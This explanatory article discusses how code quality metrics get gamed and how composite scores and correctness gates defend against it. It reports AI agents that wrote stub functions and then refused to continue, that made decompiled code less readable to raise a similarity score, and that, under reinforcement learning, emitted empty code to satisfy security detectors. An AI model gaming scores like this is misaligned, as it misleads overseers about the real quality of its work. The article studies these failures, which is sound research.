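# Gaming of single code quality metrics, and combined metrics and correctness checks as defences

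## Code quality scores and how automated systems optimise them

A code quality score is a number that a program computes from source code as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as how readable the code is, how easy it is to change, or how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. Programmers have used such scores since the 1970s to find the parts of a codebase that need attention. More recently, engineers have connected the scores to automated systems, mostly built on large language models, that write or rewrite code to raise the score. These systems can often raise the score without improving the code, and sometimes they raise it by making the code worse.

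Take a Python function that returns the price of posting a parcel:

```python
def price(weight):
    if weight <= 1:
        return 4
    if weight <= 5:
        return 7
    return 12
```

Cyclomatic complexity, one of the oldest measures, counts the decisions in a piece of code and adds one. This function contains two decisions, so it scores 3, and lower is better. A version without any branches returns the same prices and scores 1:

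```python
def price(weight):
    return 4 + 3 * (weight > 1) + 5 * (weight > 5)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the sum is correct. But the price of a six-kilogram parcel, 12, no longer appears in the code, so the reader has to add it up.

Published readability models can give high scores to code that developers rate very poorly. *Back to the Future* (2026), a paper on automatic readability assessment, includes a snippet that stores a table of month offsets in a string and uses character codes to recover the offsets. All five developers who rated it gave it the minimum score of 1 out of 5. Four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of their scores for 1,100 code samples.

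### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They imagine a regulator who wants to achieve a goal G but cannot observe it, so they accept only states of the world where a proxy measure M reaches a threshold. For code, G might be readability and M any score a tool can compute.

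Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus an error, then choosing the highest M partly selects for the error. Suppose shorter code is clearer on average. The shortest of fifty candidate programs will still be short partly because of lines like `t = p * q`, which is less clear than `total = price * quantity`. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure escapes this effect. It is fairly mild, though, because selection still helps, but by less than the score suggests. When goal and error follow normal distributions with equal spread, a candidate that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average on the goal.

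In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the code out of the range in which proxy and goal are correlated. Ordinary functions with few branches are usually easy to read. A function whose body is `return 4 + 3 * (weight > 1) + 5 * (weight > 5)` falls outside that ordinary range. The extreme case is an empty function, which can earn a perfect score on one standard index. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, points out that typical outputs avoid this failure and that optimising too hard produces outputs outside the typical range.

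Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Careful programmers tend to write clear code and comment it, so comments and clarity are correlated. Putting `# add one to i` above `i += 1` raises the comment count but does not make the code clearer.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, a contractor who is paid for every warning fixed can write `if x == None` and later get paid for changing it to `if x is None`. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures under this kind of incentive cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes.

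It is debatable whether a language model can be an adversary that manipulates the score it is judged by. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimisation against a learned score, reserved the term "adversarial" for models that actively manipulate the measure, and judged its own models too weak to do so. Most work on code scores does not need to settle this question, because gaming a score means raising it without improving, or while harming, what it is meant to measure, whether or not the model intends to.

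*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, M = G + ξ, and finds that the harm from optimising the score depends on the error ξ. A normally distributed error produces only the weak form of the law. If large errors are much more common, so that ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G correlate negatively among the highest values of M, and a further rise in the score tends to come with a loss in the goal. For code, the harm therefore depends largely on how badly a score can misjudge a single program and how easily a search finds that program. The month-offset snippet suggests that the misjudgement can be very large.

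### The standard measures

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Thomas McCabe defined it in 1976 using the control-flow graph, a diagram of which statements can follow which. For a single function, it equals the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus 2. In practice, tools count the `if`s, loops and cases and add one.

Halstead volume, from 1977, measures size by content, so line breaks do not affect it. With N for the total number of operators and operands in the code, and n for the number of different ones, the volume is

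V = N × log₂ n

Without its header and punctuation, the branching version of the parcel function has seven operators and seven operands. Nine of these 14 are different, so the volume V is 14 × log₂ 9, or about 44. The branchless version has the same counts and therefore the same volume.

The Maintainability Index puts these two together with lines of code (LOC):

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC

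where CC is cyclomatic complexity and a higher result is supposed to mean more maintainable code. The constants look oddly precise, and Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, explains where they came from. In 1992 Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister took a number of Hewlett-Packard systems, written in C and Pascal and 1,000 to 10,000 lines long. Engineers rated the maintainability of each from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister computed 40 metrics for the same systems and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. So the index summarises what some engineers thought of some programs in the late 1980s, none of which anybody had written to score well on it. Tool makers later adopted the coefficients without recalibrating them.

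The version in current tools differs slightly from the original. Microsoft, which added the index to Visual Studio in 2007, left out a term for comments and rescaled the rest:

MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC) × 100 / 171)

The reason, according to Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007), was that code near zero was already clearly hard to maintain and the differences between negative values were not useful. Microsoft's current documentation, *Code metrics*, uses the same formula and shows scores of 20 and above in green. The source code of kimun, a code measurement tool, also implements this variant, and the *maintainability index* article by NDepend, a vendor of analysis software, says nearly everyone uses it today.

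Here is the rescaled index at work on two functions:

| | V | CC | LOC | Unscaled index | Rescaled index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long function | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4 = 69.4 | about 41 |
| Short function | 100 | 2 | 10 | 171 − 23.9 − 0.5 − 37.3 = 109.3 | about 64 |

This score depends almost entirely on size. For the long function, complexity accounts for 2.3 of the 101.6 points subtracted. Removing all nine of its decisions would raise the rescaled score by 1.2, while halving its line count would raise it by 6.6. Van Deursen similarly objects that all the inputs correlate with size, so one might as well count lines. Removing the parcel function's branches raises its score from 71 to 82, but nearly all of that gain comes from having four fewer lines.

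The long function can be split into five ten-line functions, each with a fifth of the original volume, or 200. Dividing the nine decisions among them gives an average complexity of 2.8. An average piece then scores about 62, compared with 41 for the original function. If headers and calls add three lines to each piece and raise its volume to 250, it still scores about 59. In general, splitting a function into k equal pieces adds 21.4 × ln k points to the unscaled index, plus a little for the lower complexity.

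The formula does not depend on where a function is split. Splitting it into five self-contained steps would make it easier to read, but the average would rise by the same amount if one train of thought were cut into `part1` to `part5`, each passing six variables to the next. The programmer Hillel Wayne, in his newsletter essay *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, uses function size and cyclomatic complexity as examples of measures that track the legibility of one function but not always that of a whole module, because too many functions obscure how code and data flow.

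The gain from splitting code depends on the unit that a tool scores. kimun computes the index per file, so splitting a file can improve the score, but splitting functions within it does not. Van Deursen points out that complexity is spread very unevenly across a codebase, so an average tends to hide the few parts that carry the risk. A commenter on his post, who had used the index for years on systems of up to 750,000 lines, defended it as a way to decide which of two functions deserves attention first. That is a sensible use, and it doesn't make the score a target.

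Two further measures come from newer work. A linter is a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it, and it reports breaches of style rules. Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, turn its reports into a score between 0 and 1 for C code:

IQ = 1 − violations / lines of code

The rules flag `goto` statements, unexplained numbers and one- or two-letter names, among other things. Because the formula divides the number of violations by the code's length, padding raises the score. Ten violations in 40 lines give a score of 0.75, and the same ten in 80 lines give 0.875. The extra 40 lines would lower the Maintainability Index.

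Token surprisal measures how unexpected the code is to a language model, which reads code as a sequence of tokens (words, symbols or fragments of them) and assigns each a probability p given its context. The surprisal of a token is −ln p. Archibald and Thijssen average it over a function and convert it to a score:

LS = 1 − average surprisal / 10

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the score would be 0.93; at one in a hundred it would be 0.54. They strip out comments first, since natural language raises surprisal and well-documented code would suffer. Archibald and Thijssen consider the measure difficult to game, on the ground that code a model finds familiar tends to be readable, but they leave adversarial tests to future work. There is some reason for doubt: a line that repeats the line above it is also very easy to predict.

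Many studies also use an LLM judge, a language model that rates code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies on improving model-written code and re-tests some of their techniques. It treats each of these quality measures as a proxy whose validity researchers have questioned on empirical grounds.

### Three ways to optimise a score

The gentlest way to optimise a score is best-of-n, in which the system draws n candidate programs from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 4 lies on average about 1 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 100 about 2.5, so the pressure grows slowly. The candidates are the model's ordinary output, and nobody edits them to raise the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is selection without intervention, which is open to regressional errors and, with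 enough draws, extremal ones. Even so, when Kadam ranked candidates mainly by a static analyzer's findings, the chosen programs did worse on hidden tests as n grew for both of the Gemma models in the experiment (Gemma is Google's family of open models).

A feedback loop optimises a score more strongly than sampling without feedback. The model receives a score or a report on its code, revises the code, and the system scores it again. In an early loop by Archibald and Thijssen, software compiled the model's C code, compared the result with an original program and listed the functions that matched worst. The model rewrote those functions, and the system kept the new version if the score had gone up, repeating the process until the score reached a threshold. Because the model is told what is lowering the score, it can make edits that raise the score without improving the code, which is causal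 Goodhart. A few rounds of such edits may produce code that would never appear in a hundred samples drawn without feedback. The strength of the optimisation depends on the number of rounds, the detail of the report and whether the loop stops once the score is good enough.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, then samples new outputs from the altered model and repeats, often for thousands of steps. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a case of this kind of pressure, where each generation grows out of the states selected in the one before. A trick that the original model would have produced once in ten thousand attempts can become the trained model's usual answer. Trainers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which slows the process. Of the three methods, reinforcement learning can optimise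 a score the most strongly, and the failures that Kadam's review collects fit that order. Models given analyzer feedback produce fixes that satisfy the analyzer but not human reviewers, while models trained with reinforcement learning emit trivial code.

### Single measures in practice

Developers usually try to prevent this gaming by adding a gate or using a composite score. A gate is a condition, such as passing a set of tests, that code must meet before its other scores count in full. A composite score is one number computed from several measures, for instance as a weighted sum. Wayne is sceptical of weighted sums because 0.7X + 0.3Y is itself a metric, so Goodhart's law still applies. Checking whether either defence worked requires an independent measure of the same quality, one that was not used to produce or select the code.

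*Language Models for Code Optimization* (Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues, January 2025) reviewed 53 studies in which language models optimised code. Forty-two of them (79%) targeted a single performance metric, nine targeted two, and two targeted three.

The 79% figure needs careful interpretation. Running time was by far the most common metric, used in 24 studies, and it is much closer to what its users want than any readability formula. Readability and maintainability appear together in the same three studies and nowhere else, so none of those studies can be among the 79% that used a single metric. The survey also does not list correctness as a separate metric, and a study with one performance metric may well have run tests too. The survey shows that studies tend to optimise one metric at a time, but mostly for code performance, where doing so is less dangerous.

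Kadam's more recent review gives a more relevant count for quality in the wider sense. It covers 628 studies on readability and maintainability, efficiency or security, of which 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve.

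## Cleaning up decompiled code: from one similarity score to a composite score

The linter and surprisal scores introduced above come from a project by Archibald and Thijssen, of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, who wanted language models to clean up the code that decompilers produce. They first gave a model tools but no score. Then they gave it a single score, which it gamed, so they built a composite score with a gate. Their May 2026 paper describes all three phases.

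### What a decompiler produces

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and discards most of what helps a human reader, including comments and usually variable names. A decompiler turns the machine instructions back into source-like code. Malware analysts depend on decompilers because they often have to study a program by hand and rarely have its source code (Enders, Behner and colleagues, *dewolf*, 2023).

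Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps of decompilation in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*. The decompiler loads the file and translates its bytes into assembly instructions. It rewrites these in an intermediate notation that is the same for every processor, and builds a control-flow graph. It then analyses the graph and how values move through it to work out where functions begin and end, which parameters they take and what types the data probably have. Finally, it arranges the code into loops and `if` statements, with a `goto` where nothing else fits, and prints the result, typically as C.

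The decompiler has to invent names, because the file no longer contains any. Ghidra, a widely used decompiler from the US National Security Agency, might turn a C version of the parcel function into something like this:

```c
undefined4 FUN_00101169(int param_1)
{
  undefined4 uVar1;
  if (param_1 < 2) {
    uVar1 = 4;
  }
  else if (param_1 < 6) {
    uVar1 = 7;
  }
  else {
    uVar1 = 12;
  }
  return uVar1;
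}
```

The number in the function's name is its address, and `undefined4` means four bytes of unknown type. The logic is intact, but nothing in the code suggests parcels or prices. In a 200-line function, a reader has to work out what dozens of such names mean.

Decompilers also make mistakes. In *FuzzFlesh*, Gorzynski and Donaldson call valid code that misrepresents the program a "misdecompilation". Liu and colleagues give an example in which the more readable output is the wrong one. Their function checks five signed integers in turn and returns the position of the first that isn't positive. The decompiler Angr produces a tidy chain of `if`s but treats the integers as unsigned, so negative inputs give wrong answers. Ghidra's version is correct but harder to read, and contains the line `return (0 < e) + 4`, much like the branchless parcel function.

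*LLM4Decompile* (2024) ran test cases on Ghidra's raw output, and only 20.1% of it passed on average, partly because Ghidra doesn't aim to produce code that will run again. Archibald and Thijssen describe decompiler output as functionally correct in their abstract, but later write that most of it doesn't compile, which matters a good deal for their results.

### Phase 1: tools without a score

In the first phase, an agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools) controlled Ghidra directly. It could decompile functions, rename symbols and change types, and it chose what to work on and in what order.

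The agent analysed the first few functions carefully and then began writing stubs (functions with placeholder bodies). In programs with hundreds of functions, it genuinely analysed only 10–15% of the functions. It also misremembered the parameters of earlier functions when it reached the code that called them, so names and types were inconsistent across the program. Eventually it refused to continue.

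Archibald and Thijssen blame the lack of a measurable objective. They may be right, but when they added a score in the second phase, they also began splitting the work into short sessions, each with a fresh agent and a request for one small improvement, because they had found that long sessions produced worse code. Shorter sessions alone might have prevented much of the forgetting and many of the stubs, and the paper doesn't separate their effect from that of the score.

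### Phase 2: rewarding similarity to the original

The second phase was based on the sensible assumption that if the cleaned-up C code compiles to much the same program as the original, the agent probably hasn't broken anything. Archibald and Thijssen considered methods that come closer to comparing behaviour, such as symbolic execution, which works out a program's results for whole classes of inputs at once, but judged them too resource-intensive for the benefit. They used radare2, an open-source reverse engineering toolkit, to compare each function's control-flow graph with that of its counterpart in the original program, which gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Where the graph comparison failed, they used a substitute score weighted 50% on size, 30% on basic blocks (stretches of code without a jump) and 20% on individual instructions.

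The feedback loop described earlier used this score, keeping a new version only if it scored higher. First drafts typically scored 0.5 to 0.7, and scores rose to 0.85 to 0.95 within a few rounds.

But the code was getting harder to read. Before refinement, a function that adds up an array had a loop containing `result += arr[i]`. Afterwards, the running total and the loop counter were both called `rax`, a processor register name, and `arr[i]` had become `*(arr + rax * 8)`, an address calculation. In other places the agent kept names like `var_48`, avoided working out types and preserved odd control flow. It even wrote stack cookies by hand, which are check values that a compiler normally inserts to detect memory corruption.

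The second version of the array function probably isn't an agent's verbatim output. Its inner `rax` shadows the outer one that the function returns, so it would return 0 for every array. If an agent did write it, the similarity score rewarded code that was wrong as well as unreadable.

According to Archibald and Thijssen, the decline happened because changing little was the easiest way to score well. The decompiler's awkward output already closely follows the structure of the original program, which is a fixed target. Rewriting a strange loop as a natural one risks producing code that compiles to a different graph. This explanation also fits the handwritten stack cookies, since the original program's cookie check adds a branch to the graph, and copying the check into the source reproduces that branch.

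Variable names, however, don't affect the compiled instructions, so `result` and `rax` earn the same similarity score. The agent neither gained nor lost by replacing `result` with `rax`, and it had the register names in front of it while matching the function to its assembly code, register by register.

The score that the agent gamed was a fidelity check, used as a proxy for correctness, which may well have improved as the score rose. Archibald and Thijssen write that this phase achieved functional equivalence, though they had measured only structure. Readability suffered, which they had wanted but left out of the score.

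### The Quantitative Readability Score

For the third phase, Archibald and Thijssen built the Quantitative Readability Score (QRS), which keeps the similarity comparison as a gate and adds three readability measures:

QRS = gate × (0.34 LS + 0.33 SS + 0.33 IQ)

The gate is 1 if the recompiled code has a similarity of at least 0.85 to the original, and 0.1 otherwise. LS, or Lexical Surprisal, is the token surprisal score from the previous section, and a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, supplies its values. IQ, or Idiomatic Quality, is the linter score. SS, or Structural Simplicity, is new:

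SS = 1 − [0.50 × min(CC/20, 1) + 0.30 × min(depth/8, 1) + 0.20 × min(lines/200, 1)]

Like the other two, Structural Simplicity runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It combines cyclomatic complexity (CC), the depth of nested loops and conditions, and the number of lines, each capped at a value considered very bad. A bubble sort with two nested loops, one comparison and fifteen lines has a complexity of 4 and a depth of 3. It loses 0.10 for complexity, 0.11 for depth and 0.015 for length, for a score of about 0.77.

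Idiomatic Quality targets the habits from the second phase most directly. Its ten linter rules cover decompiler names and pointer arithmetic, so `*(arr + rax * 8)` now lowers the score. They also cover unexplained numbers, so the bare 7 and 12 count against the original parcel function as much as against the decompiled one.

The weights are nearly equal because Archibald and Thijssen considered the three measures equally important. They offer the weights as guidance and expect other users to adjust them.

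Their example of a full calculation is a function named `compute_hash`, with a similarity of 0.94, LS of 0.82, SS of 0.68 and IQ of 0.71:

QRS = 1 × (0.34 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 0.68 + 0.33 × 0.71) ≈ 0.74

This is just below 0.75, the level they consider easy to understand. If the similarity had been 0.84, the same function would have scored 0.074.

Most decompiled code doesn't compile at first, so if the gate were zero for code that fails the check, every early version would score zero however much its readability improved. With a gate of 0.1, raising the weighted average from 0.5 to 0.6 still raises the score from 0.05 to 0.06, which gives the agent a faint signal while it is still fixing compiler errors. D-LiFT, a method for training models to improve decompiled code, also gives credit for readability only after an accuracy check.

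Archibald and Thijssen designed the QRS with gaming in mind. The measures mostly subtract points for bad patterns rather than award them for good ones, since an agent can easily scatter good-looking patterns through the code. The equal weights are meant to make an agent improve at least two measures to reach the threshold. They state that a designer should assume the model has access to the formulas. Their arguments for the individual measures are less careful. They write that Structural Simplicity is hard to game because lowering complexity takes real refactoring, and that refactoring goes along with readability, but the branchless parcel function is a small counterexample.

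### The two experiments

Archibald and Thijssen generated a test corpus of 210 small C programs, 10,454 lines in all. The programs implement familiar routines such as bubble sort, binary search, linked lists and printing a string backwards. A Ghidra script produced the first decompiled C version of each. In each iteration, the system computed the scores, wrote guidance about the weakest measure and passed both to an agent in a prompt of about 600 tokens. This repeated until the program reached the thresholds for both QRS and similarity or the run ended without success.

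In the first experiment, the agent could only edit code. In the second, it could also run commands, so it could compile the code and read the errors.

| | Without commands | With commands |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 1,453 | 826 |
| Programs that failed to reach the threshold | 53 | 18 |
| Mean gain in QRS | 0.420 | 0.509 |
| Mean gain in similarity | 0.484 | 0.582 |

Access to a compiler clearly helped, though each iteration took longer. Archibald and Thijssen doubt that the total number of tokens fell. They also tried discarding every iteration that lowered the QRS, just as the loop in the second phase had discarded those that lowered similarity. This didn't improve the results, and the process seemed to get stuck at versions that no small edit could improve.

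Some of the paper's claims are inconsistent. It gives 21 programs as 23.33% of the corpus, but 21 of 210 is 10%. It reports the benefit of command execution as both 0.089 and 0.26. It reports that no iteration lowered the QRS or the similarity, but also that a QRS drop lasting one or two iterations could lead to a larger gain later. The corpus has 210 programs but "12 unique binaries", and the paper doesn't explain how the two numbers relate. If most of the 210 are variants of twelve programs, the experiments cover a much narrower range of code than the corpus size suggests.

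The averages of 5.92 and 2.933 iterations per program are both too low by exactly one, since 1,453 / 210 is 6.92 and 826 / 210 is 3.933. They probably leave out the initial pass.

A more serious problem is that the reported mean gains in similarity are lower than the gate and the published formula allow. According to Archibald and Thijssen, none of the decompiled programs compiled at first, so all of them started with a similarity of 0.1. In the first experiment, 157 programs reached a QRS of 0.75, which under the formula requires a similarity of at least 0.85, a gain of at least 0.75 each. Even if the other 53 programs gained nothing, the mean gain would be at least 0.56, but Archibald and Thijssen report 0.484. For the second experiment, the same calculation gives at least 0.69, but they report 0.582.

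This may be because the experiments used a looser gate than the one in the formula. The paper counts similarity failures in the first experiment against a threshold of 0.5, not 0.85. A gate at 0.5 would have excluded very little, because the first drafts in the second phase already scored 0.5 to 0.7.

### How much of the gain was readability

The gate could account for all of the mean QRS gains of 0.420 and 0.509, even if readability didn't improve. For example, a decompiled program with a weighted average of 0.6 has a QRS of 0.06 while it doesn't compile. If the agent repairs the compiler errors without changing the program's readability, and the program passes the gate, its QRS rises to 0.60. That gain of 0.54 is larger than the mean gain in either experiment.

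The breakdown by component supports the same conclusion. Similarity and Idiomatic Quality contributed most of the improvement, while Lexical Surprisal and Structural Simplicity hardly changed. Archibald and Thijssen take this as a good sign. They describe surprisal as a stabilising measure that would reveal hallucinations, and attribute the flat simplicity scores to the simple programs in the corpus.

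The explanation for Structural Simplicity is convincing. A bubble sort scores 0.77 whatever its variables are called, so there was little to gain. The flat surprisal scores are harder to accept. Archibald and Thijssen illustrate the purpose of Lexical Surprisal by comparing a function that uses names like `arr` and `max` with a version that uses `param_1` and `iVar2`. Cleaning up decompiled code mostly involves replacing the second kind of name with the first. If the agents did that 210 times and surprisal barely changed, the measure isn't sensitive to what it was supposed to detect. If they didn't do it, the code can't have become much more readable. Either way, the composite seems to have worked on this corpus much like a single linter score behind a gate.

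Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying and Assessing Code Understandability in Java Decompilation*, provide some outside evidence on measures of this kind. Two graduate students compared 1,287 decompiled Java files with the original source and classified each as less understandable, about the same or more understandable, with a third student to settle disagreements. The researchers then checked whether two automatic measures, perplexity and Cognitive Complexity, could reproduce the classification. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal. Cognitive Complexity counts breaks in the flow of a program and adds points for nesting, so it resembles the larger part of Structural Simplicity.

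Neither perplexity nor Cognitive Complexity did well. Perplexity had a macro F1-score of 0.40 and Cognitive Complexity 0.47, where 1 is perfect and the three categories count equally. Answering "about the same" for every file would score 0.28. Perplexity identified 68 of the 270 files that the students found less understandable.

These results don't carry over directly, because the perplexity came from a simple statistical model based on the previous four words, and the students ignored variable names, which matter a lot in decompiled C. The linter approach also has some support. When Qin and colleagues extended Cognitive Complexity with six rules for patterns such as deep nesting and unexplained numbers, the score on new files rose to 0.86. Rules written for the specific faults of decompilers may be a better guide than general measures of familiarity or complexity.

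Researchers also disagree about what a decompiler should aim for. *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (Basque, Bajaj et al., 2024) argues that the best output is the one closest to the original source, not the one with the fewest `goto`s or the lowest complexity. Programmers do write `goto`s and complicated functions, and the QRS penalises both, so an agent that faithfully restored such a function would score lower than one that simplified it. An analyst who only wants to know what a piece of malware does may prefer the simplified version, but one who wants to identify the author or match the code to a known library probably won't.

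### Whether the composite resisted gaming

Archibald and Thijssen conclude that combining three readability measures with a similarity gate limits how much agents can game the score. The experiments can't really support this, because they used the QRS both to guide the agents and to grade the results. If an agent had found a way to raise the QRS without making the code more readable, the results would look the same.

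They acknowledge that "an improvement in QRS demonstrates that the agent optimized for QRS" and does not independently confirm that a human analyst would find the code easier to read. They call human validation a priority for future work and suggest asking people to rate code before and after refinement, or timing analysts as they answer questions about it. Until then, they want readers to treat the QRS as a proxy. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they state that the method improves readability without sacrificing correctness.

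Nobody rated the code in either experiment. This is especially unfortunate because the similarity score kept rising throughout the second phase, and people noticed the failure only when someone looked at the code. Archibald and Thijssen mention reviewing some code in the third phase too, but they report no systematic results.

An automatic check was also possible. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey, describes the Relative Readability Index, a measure designed for decompiled C that correlates with human judgments. The index was not used to guide the agents, so it would have been independent. *SK2Decompile* (2025) found that the original implementation favours simple programs, because its parser often fails on code with user-defined types, and used a modified version. Even with this flaw, readers could have learned more about gaming from the index than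 from another QRS average.

The experiments also lack a comparison group. A test of whether the composite score prevents gaming would run the same agents on the same 210 programs with similarity as the only score and compare the resulting code. The second phase isn't a substitute for this test, because Archibald and Thijssen don't report running it on these programs, and the guidance in the prompts changed along with the score.

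A single-shot baseline is missing too, and there is reason to think it would have done well. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) gave decompiled functions to a language model once, with a fixed prompt and no score. An LLM judge that didn't know which version was which rated Ghidra's raw output 1.46 out of 5 for usefulness and the refined output 4.89. These ratings can't be compared with the QRS because the functions and the measure were different. But if one request can bring small functions close to the top of a readability scale, it is unclear what several rounds of scoring add, apart from code that compiles.

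The agents put only mild pressure on the QRS. They stopped once they reached the thresholds, on average after a few iterations. They saw their scores for each measure and some guidance, but not the formulas. The QRS was designed for a harder situation, in which the model knows how each measure works. Giving an agent a few thousand iterations and a copy of the paper would test the QRS much better.

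### Familiar programs and an indirect check

The choice of programs made the task easier in two ways. Archibald and Thijssen selected programs for which a compilable, similar version was achievable with reasonable effort, which excluded hard cases. They also included bubble sort, which a language model has seen thousands of times, so it may recognise the function from its general shape and supply the standard names from memory.

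Asjad tested this possibility with 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones written for the study. The model refined each function twice. Before the second attempt, a program randomly swapped the decompiler's names at every occurrence, so that a loop's counter, its limit check and its increment could all refer to different variables. The swap barely changed how closely the model's new names matched the original ones, and the output stayed just as readable. A second model from another company gave the same result.

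The experiment shows that models can produce fluent, well-named code from an input that no longer makes sense, with nothing to warn the reader. For a corpus of textbook routines, high readability is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the program. The experiment doesn't prove that the models were reproducing memorised code. The swap left the arithmetic and the loops in place, so a model could still guess `count` from a variable that goes up by one. The names the models chose also matched the originals better than chance on the new functions, which no model can have memorised.

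So the gate alone has to catch code that is readable but wrong, and it doesn't test behaviour. Changing `return 12` to `return 13` in the parcel function doesn't change its control-flow graph, and neither does Angr's mistake of treating signed integers as unsigned. Archibald and Thijssen acknowledge that high similarity doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. They maintain that the similarity score reliably detects errors from the edits agents usually make, such as renaming and simplifying, but they don't report an experiment to support this.

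Other studies suggest that such errors are common. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) used a text-matching score to measure a related kind of round-trip similarity on randomly generated programs decompiled by Meta's LLMCompiler model. The score did not predict whether the recompiled program ran correctly. Liu and colleagues had language models repair the output of five decompilers until it compiled, a task close to that of the agents in the second experiment. With the best combination of decompiler and model, 22.3% of the programs matched the original's output at least partly, and 1.2% matched it exactly. The share that compiled was about 50 percentage points higher than the share that matched at least partly.

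The gap is smaller for models trained specifically for the task. In *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), one such model produced code that compiled in 91.73% of cases and behaved correctly in 79.45%. About one in eight of the programs that compiled still behaved incorrectly.

Decompilation researchers usually run the same unit tests on the original and the decompiled code, as *SK2Decompile* does. Unit tests can't cover every input either, and for large or malicious programs they may be hard to write or unsafe to run. But the 210 programs in these experiments do simple tasks, such as sorting numbers and printing strings backwards, so running each one before and after refinement and comparing the output would have taken little effort.

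## Training models on a single quality score

The agents in the decompilation experiments stopped once their code reached a threshold, and nothing they learned from one program carried over to the next. Reinforcement learning removes both limits, because it changes the model and continues for as long as the trainer chooses. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on a quality score alone, on unit tests alone and on both together. They call the combined method REAL.

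### How REAL scores a program

REAL looks for either security faults or maintainability faults, depending on the task. Its security detectors cover 18 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. One of these is SQL injection, where a user types text that a database then executes as part of a command:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < " + limit)
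cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < ?", (limit,))
```

If a user enters `0 OR 1=1` as the limit, the upper line returns every room. The lower line passes the text to the database as a plain value, so the trick fails. To find such faults, the detector rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes data easier to trace. It then looks for a path from user input to a database call with no safeguard along the way. It probably flags some safe code too, because it recognises safeguards by rules of thumb and Yao and colleagues prioritised catching every vulnerability over avoiding false alarms.

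For maintainability, REAL uses MyPy, a static type checker for Python. MyPy reports functions that don't declare their types and operations that don't fit the declared ones, such as dividing a piece of text by a number. The parcel function from the first section would fail because `def price(weight):` declares no types. Changing this line to `def price(weight: float) -> int:` would fix it. This check covers only a narrow part of maintainability, since a program full of meaningless names can pass.

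The quality reward is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The test reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. REAL combines them as

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × tests

and gives −1 to code that doesn't run. Yao and colleagues describe the combination as an average, so α is 0.5. For the parcel function, that gives:

| Program | Quality | Tests | Quality-only reward | Combined reward |
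|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| With types declared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Types declared, but always returns 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

On quality alone, a function that charges nothing for every parcel beats one that works.

### Training on quality alone

In early experiments on PurpleLLaMA, a security dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for code quality. It learned to write empty code or comments, which gave a detector nothing to flag. They report no numbers for these experiments, but they later ran a controlled version with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test sets are SecCodePLT+, with 164 tasks on various security weaknesses; SafeSQL, with 85 tasks on database queries; and APPS+, with 519 algorithm problems that MyPy checks for maintainability. In the table, a correct program passes all its unit tests and a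 clean one has no detector findings.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct, before | Correct, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | SecCodePLT+ | 12.8% | 7.3% | 36.0% | 92.7% |
| 0.5B | SafeSQL | 41.2% | 35.3% | 54.1% | 100% |
| 0.5B | APPS+ | 19.7% | 4.4% | 21.8% | 99.8% |
| 3B | SecCodePLT+ | 28.0% | 15.9% | 33.5% | 90.2% |
| 3B | SafeSQL | 60.0% | 55.3% | 45.9% | 100% |
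| 3B | APPS+ | 49.9% | 46.6% | 14.1% | 93.8% |
| 7B | SecCodePLT+ | 29.9% | 34.1% | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| 7B | SafeSQL | 64.7% | 63.5% | 88.2% | 100% |
| 7B | APPS+ | 59.0% | 56.5% | 15.8% | 94.4% |

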